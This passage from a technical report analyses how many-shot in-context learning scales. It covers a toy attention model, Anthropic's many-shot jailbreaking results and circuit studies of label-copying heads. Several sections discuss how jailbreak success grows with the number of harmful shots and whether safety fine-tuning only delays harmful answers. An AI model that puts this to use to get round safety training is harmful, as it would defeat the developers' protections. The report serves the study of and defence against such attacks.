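If all the shots are identical, as in a prompt that repeats one token, only the start token keeps the output from its limit. The difference between the output and its limit is proportional to c/(n + c), so it shrinks as 1/n once n is well above c.

In a list of real shots like "grass: green, blood: red", each shot's vector contains the shared task (name the colour) plus something specific to that shot (say "green"). By the central limit theorem, the average of n random differences shrinks as 1/√n. The start token's effect shrinks faster, as 1/n, so in long prompts the differences between shots matter more.

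With an invented c of 4, the two gaps are:

| Shots (n) | Start token's share, c/(n + c) | Gap from varied shots, 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20% | 25% |
| 256 | 1.5% | 6.3% |

The first column gives the gap as a fraction of the distance between the start token's vector and v, and the second gives it as a fraction of the typical distance between one shot's vector and v. Increasing the number of shots 16-fold reduces the first gap 13-fold and the second fourfold. The first falls less than 16-fold because c is not negligible at 16 shots.

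Dividing the top and bottom of c/(n + c) by c gives (1 + n/c)^(−1), which is the bounded power law with an exponent of 1 and n_c = c. Arora and colleagues had objected that the bounded law lacked a theoretical justification, and the start token provides a partial one. It also gives n_c a physical meaning, as the start token's weight relative to a single shot. In the earlier invented curve with n_c = 15, the start token would have 15 times the weight of a single shot and receive 48% of the head's attention at 16 shots. However, averaging exponential curves produces the same formula, so a good fit doesn't show that a start token is responsible.

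### From the head's output to a probability

The rest of the network turns the head's output into a probability for the specified answer. Anthropic approximates this step with a first-order expansion, which replaces a smooth function with a straight line near one point. Close to the limit, the gap between the probability and its limiting value is proportional to the same gap for the head's output, so both gaps have the same exponent, 1 for identical shots and 1/2 for varied ones. The gap in NLL also has this exponent, as long as the limiting probability is above zero.

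Suppose the log odds on the answer are 3 − 10s, where s is the start token's share of attention, and c is still 4. The probability of the answer then rises towards 95.3% as s falls towards 0.

| Shots (n) | Start token's share | Probability | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% | 73% |
| 16 | 20% | 73% | 86% |
| 64 | 5.9% | 92% | 93% |
| 256 | 1.5% | 94.5% | 94.6% |

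The approximation is accurate from about 64 shots, when only 3.5 percentage points of the rise remain. It is inaccurate on the steep part between 0 and 16 shots, which a developer needs to forecast. An exponent estimated from the NLL above its floor at 16 and 256 shots would also be 1.27, although the derivation gives 1.

The preprint's final line is weaker than a power law, because it only bounds the probability after n shots by the limiting probability plus C n^(−α). If an attack grows more likely with each shot, its probability never exceeds the limit, so this bound holds whatever the shape of the curve. The same reasoning also gives an upper bound on how far the probability is below its limit, but the actual gap could shrink much faster.

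### A different exponent in the published version

The version that Anthropic published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 changes the result for varied shots by averaging over random prompts. Shots in different prompts may push the head's output in opposite directions, and these errors cancel to first order. The remaining second-order term depends on the curvature of the probability near the limit and shrinks as 1/n. The exponent is therefore 1 for both identical and varied shots.

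Suppose the limiting log odds are again 3, and the peculiarities of a single shot typically shift them by 4. At 16 shots, the probability for one prompt is typically off by about 4.5 percentage points, and the average over prompts is off by about 2. At 256 shots, the error for one prompt is four times smaller, about 1.1 points, and the error in the average is about 16 times smaller, about 0.13 points.

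Published ICL curves are averages over many prompts, so they should be compared with the exponent of 1. That is far from the rough estimate of 0.08 for Claude 2.0 on policy-breaking requests, which ignores the floor. It is also far from Xiong and colleagues' 0.5 for ordinary text, which matches the preprint's value for varied shots. The derivation does not depend on model size, but Anthropic found larger exponents in larger models on many tasks.

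The form c/(n + c) could produce different apparent exponents if the measured curves are still far from their limit. On logarithmic axes, the magnitude of its slope is n/(n + c), so with c = 100 it is 0.09 at 10 shots, 0.5 at 100 and 0.91 at 1,000. A larger model with a smaller c would then appear to have a larger exponent over the same range of shots. But the slope would keep steepening as the prompt grew, whereas the psychopathy curves settled into straight lines.

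The double scaling law offers some support because its exponent is the same for models of every size, but the law failed on the psychopathy questions.

### A test of the start token's share

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) comes closest to testing the toy model. It traces how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar".

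About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence, such as complaint or compliment, into the record for the label that follows it. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, then attend from the end of the prompt to the labels whose class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels. The rest of a reader's attention goes mostly to the first token of the prompt, which is the first word in Qwen and SmolLM3 because they have no special start token.

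Gao and Gao derived a formula for the share of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels:

m = n_m e^L / (n_m e^L + (N − n_m) + R)

N is the number of labels, n_m is the number that match, L is how much higher a matching label scores than a non-matching one, and R is the combined weight of the first token and all the other text. If every label matches, the formula becomes n/(n + c) with c = R/e^L. This is the toy model's share for the shots, so testing the formula also tests the toy model's main assumption.

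They fitted the formula to prompts with 12 examples spread over two to six classes. It came within 0.1 of the measured share at every setting for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. They used the same constants to predict the share when each class had only one example, and the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

The formula failed on longer prompts. Gao and Gao had set a target of a median error below 0.07 for prompts with 18 examples, but the errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the formula overpredicted attention to matching labels for more than 90% of heads. The first token's share of attention barely changed with prompt length, staying at 34–36% in Qwen's sharpest reader heads at both 12 and 18 examples. In the toy model, a share of 35% at 12 examples means that c is about 6.5, which gives 26% at 18 examples.

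When the start token's share of attention is constant, the toy model's 1/n term for that token disappears. Gao and Gao can describe this behaviour but not yet explain it. Their evidence comes from a labelling task, covers only a 1.5-fold increase in prompt length, from 12 shots to 18, and concerns attention rather than the probability of an answer. Still, a developer needs to forecast much further than that, and the toy model's mechanism did not hold even over this short range.

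### Task vectors and function vectors

The idea of a single bottleneck comes from two 2023 findings. Hendel and colleagues took the activations at the last token of a prompt with examples, at a middle layer, and inserted them into a prompt without examples. The model then performed the demonstrated task, and they called the inserted activations a task vector. Todd and colleagues built function vectors from the outputs of a few attention heads, which they chose by measuring each head's causal effect on the answer. Anthropic notes that both teams used roughly ten shots, so the toy model extends their results to much longer prompts than they studied.

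Yin and Steinhardt later confirmed that function-vector heads matter most for few-shot accuracy in larger models, so they are a sensible basis for a simplified model. But there are many such heads, and other heads serve other purposes. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) cites studies that found heads that promote wrong answers when the examples are misleading and components that favour certain positions in the prompt, neither of which the toy model includes.

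Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured how task vectors change as examples arrive. Their tasks included simple operations on letters, such as giving the next letter or the capital, and they mainly used a 7-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek. With no examples, the vector was the same whatever the task. As examples arrived, each task's vector moved in its own direction. They separated the distance from the ideal vector, the one that infinitely many examples would give, into two parts:

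- The bias is the distance between the average vector over many prompts and the ideal one. It fell roughly as 1/n.
- The variance is the average squared distance between one prompt's vector and the average vector. It also fell roughly as 1/n, so the typical distance fell as 1/√n.

These are the two rates in the toy model, the first for the start token and the second for varied shots. Jiang and colleagues also proved them for one layer of simplified attention, where the average output is a mixture of the zero-shot and infinite-shot outputs.

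That is the best internal evidence for the toy model, but the measured bias depends on which vector replaces the ideal one, which would require an impossible prompt with infinitely many examples. If the replacement came from the longest prompt in the experiment, the bias would fall to zero at that length by construction. The team also didn't use the vectors to predict the probability of an answer at each number of shots.

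The result doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and Gao's. A task vector sums the contributions of many heads across many layers, and its average can approach a limit even if some heads in later layers keep a fixed share of their attention on the first token.

Two other findings from Jiang and colleagues don't fit the toy model. Wrong examples did more damage late in the prompt than early, so shots don't count equally. The task information also became most compact in the middle layers even in Mamba, a network that updates a running state and has no attention heads. The rates may therefore reflect averaging in general, much as a simple counting procedure produced power laws for Liu and colleagues.

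*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) supports the idea that a limit exists. In very long prompts, a softmax head computes a fixed linear function of the current token. This function depends on the head's weights and the prompt's overall statistics, but not on the particular examples. The result describes where a curve ends up, but forecasting the curve also requires knowing how fast it gets there.

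### Beliefs in the activations

A Bayesian account could be tied to the network in a similar way, by finding where the model's activations represent its belief in a persona and tracking how that belief changes. Bigelow and colleagues draw this belief as an arrow that turns from the neutral persona towards the target persona as shots or steering accumulate. They assumed this arrow in their theory and did not measure it. The arrow turns with the logarithm of the number of shots, whereas evidence in their fitted formula grows as n^(1−β).

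Only the logarithmic version produces a power law. Measuring the activations could settle which version is right. Researchers could take the steering vector for a persona, record how far the unsteered activations lie along it at each number of shots, and compare the result with the log odds fitted to behaviour.

Anthropic did something similar for the labels that mark who is speaking. It averaged activations at the user's and the assistant's labels over 1,000 conversations and took the difference. Then it replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange", and measured how well the activations at those words aligned with that difference. Over the first few shots, the activations came to match the correct speaker, even in conversations that began with the wrong one.

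This shows the network learning the format from the prompt, but it doesn't explain the jailbreaking curves. If the new labels soon acted just like the real ones, the curves for different formats should converge. The measured curves stayed roughly parallel instead.

### Deriving curves in small transformers

Researchers can derive more when they control the training data and the network is small enough to analyse. Reddy (2023) and Nguyen and Reddy (2024) derived learning curves for small transformers that learn to classify items from examples in the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues based one of their settings on Nguyen and Reddy's task. In that task, each sequence lists noisy items labelled 0 or 1, then repeats one item without its label, which the transformer has to supply.

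However, the horizontal axis of these curves is the amount of training, and the sequence length is fixed. They explain when a network learns to use its prompt and when it memorises the training items instead. A forecast for many-shot prompts requires a fixed network and a growing prompt.

Gao and Gao built a three-layer transformer with hand-chosen weights. It reproduced their attention formula exactly because they built it from that formula. When they limited how much each reader could contribute, the advantage of the right label over the wrong one grew from 0.16 nats with one reader to 2.53 with twenty. They also trained small transformers from scratch, which was more informative because it explained a feature of the large models that the number of shots doesn't capture.

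### What circuits could add

In Qwen3-4B, the readers' attention depends on whether any label in the prompt has appeared twice. Gao and Gao compared pairs of four-example prompts, one with two labels that appeared twice each and the other with four labels that appeared once each. Sixteen heads in early layers detect the repetition, and later heads combine their results into a single direction in the activations at the end of the prompt. The readers attend to the labels when this signal is present. Otherwise, they attend mostly to the first token, and the model usually doesn't answer with a label.

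To check this, Gao and Gao added the direction to prompts without repeated labels. In three of the readers, the score of the first token dropped by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 relative to the matching labels, which in the toy model corresponds to dividing c by about 6, 26 and 38. A random direction of the same size changed the score by at most 0.2. So c depends on what the prompt contains, but a formula whose only input is n gives the same prediction for both prompts in a pair, since n = 4 in both.

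Experiments with small transformers suggest that this switch develops when retrieving a label helps on only some training examples. When retrieval always helped, no switch appeared. Gao and Gao then made the answers unpredictable whenever no label repeated. The model learned the task in four of five training runs, and it developed a switch in all four.

This is the best argument for circuits as a forecasting tool. With a circuit, researchers could identify inputs that trigger a shift without testing them, and find which part of the network to edit to prevent it. Some of Gao and Gao's interventions carried over to new prompts. Removing 20 readers picked on one set of prompts reduced the right label's advantage by 0.74 nats on another set. Removing 24 heads that push against the most recent label, which Gao and Gao call brakes, raised the advantage by 1.39 nats.

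Their record on predicting the effects of edits is mixed, though:

| Edit or measurement | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the seven heads that write most to the answer | Lose 0.3–0.5 nats | Lost 0.16, with a margin of error that includes zero |
| Fine-tune on many-shot prompts | Stronger brakes | Brakes unchanged, readers three times as important |
| Switch from invented labels to meaningful words | At most ten further late heads matter | 37 did |
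| Compare the instruction-tuned model with the base model | Only the pull of the words' meanings grows | That and the pull of the examples both grew about 2.5-fold |

The prediction in the second row, the one closest to what a safety team would want to know, was wrong. The last row is more encouraging because heads identified in the base model still did most of the retrieval after instruction tuning. A developer might not need to find the circuit again after every round of training.

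Circuits can also explain some effects of model size, which the toy model leaves out. Across four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the combined effect of the readers grew from 2.1 to 5.9 nats. Larger models were also better at following examples whose labels contradicted the words' meanings. All these measurements used 12-example prompts, so they explain the height of the curve at one point but not why larger models have larger exponents.

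### What would anchor a curve

To derive a learning curve from the network, researchers would need to measure a parameter inside the model and use it to predict the curve before fitting anything to behaviour. Finding an internal quantity that rises as the NLL falls isn't enough, because many quantities change as a prompt gets longer.

The toy model's c is a natural candidate. The model's output depends on n only through n/c, so if c is ten times larger, the same behaviour takes ten times as many shots. Researchers could measure c with each of the speaker labels that Anthropic tried and predict the ratio of shots needed from the ratio of the c values. This would also test whether changes in attention explain why the formats shifted the intercept but not the slope. Finding the head would help only if this prediction were more accurate than a formula fitted to the same short prompts.

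The same measurement could be useful after safety training. In the toy model, training that raises c only delays the behaviour. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning apparently flattened the curve, which would require the later layers to respond less to the head's output. Researchers could check this by inserting the head's output from a long prompt into a short one, before and after fine-tuning, and comparing the answers. If the inserted output still produced the harmful answer after fine-tuning, the training would probably have changed only how much information the head passes on from the examples, and a longer prompt might overcome it.

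Jiang and colleagues measured a rate inside a model but didn't predict a behavioural curve from it. Gao and Gao came closer, since they fixed their constants and their standard of success before looking at the longer prompts. But they fitted those constants to attention and then forecast attention, so even a successful forecast would not have tested the step from attention to the probability of an answer.
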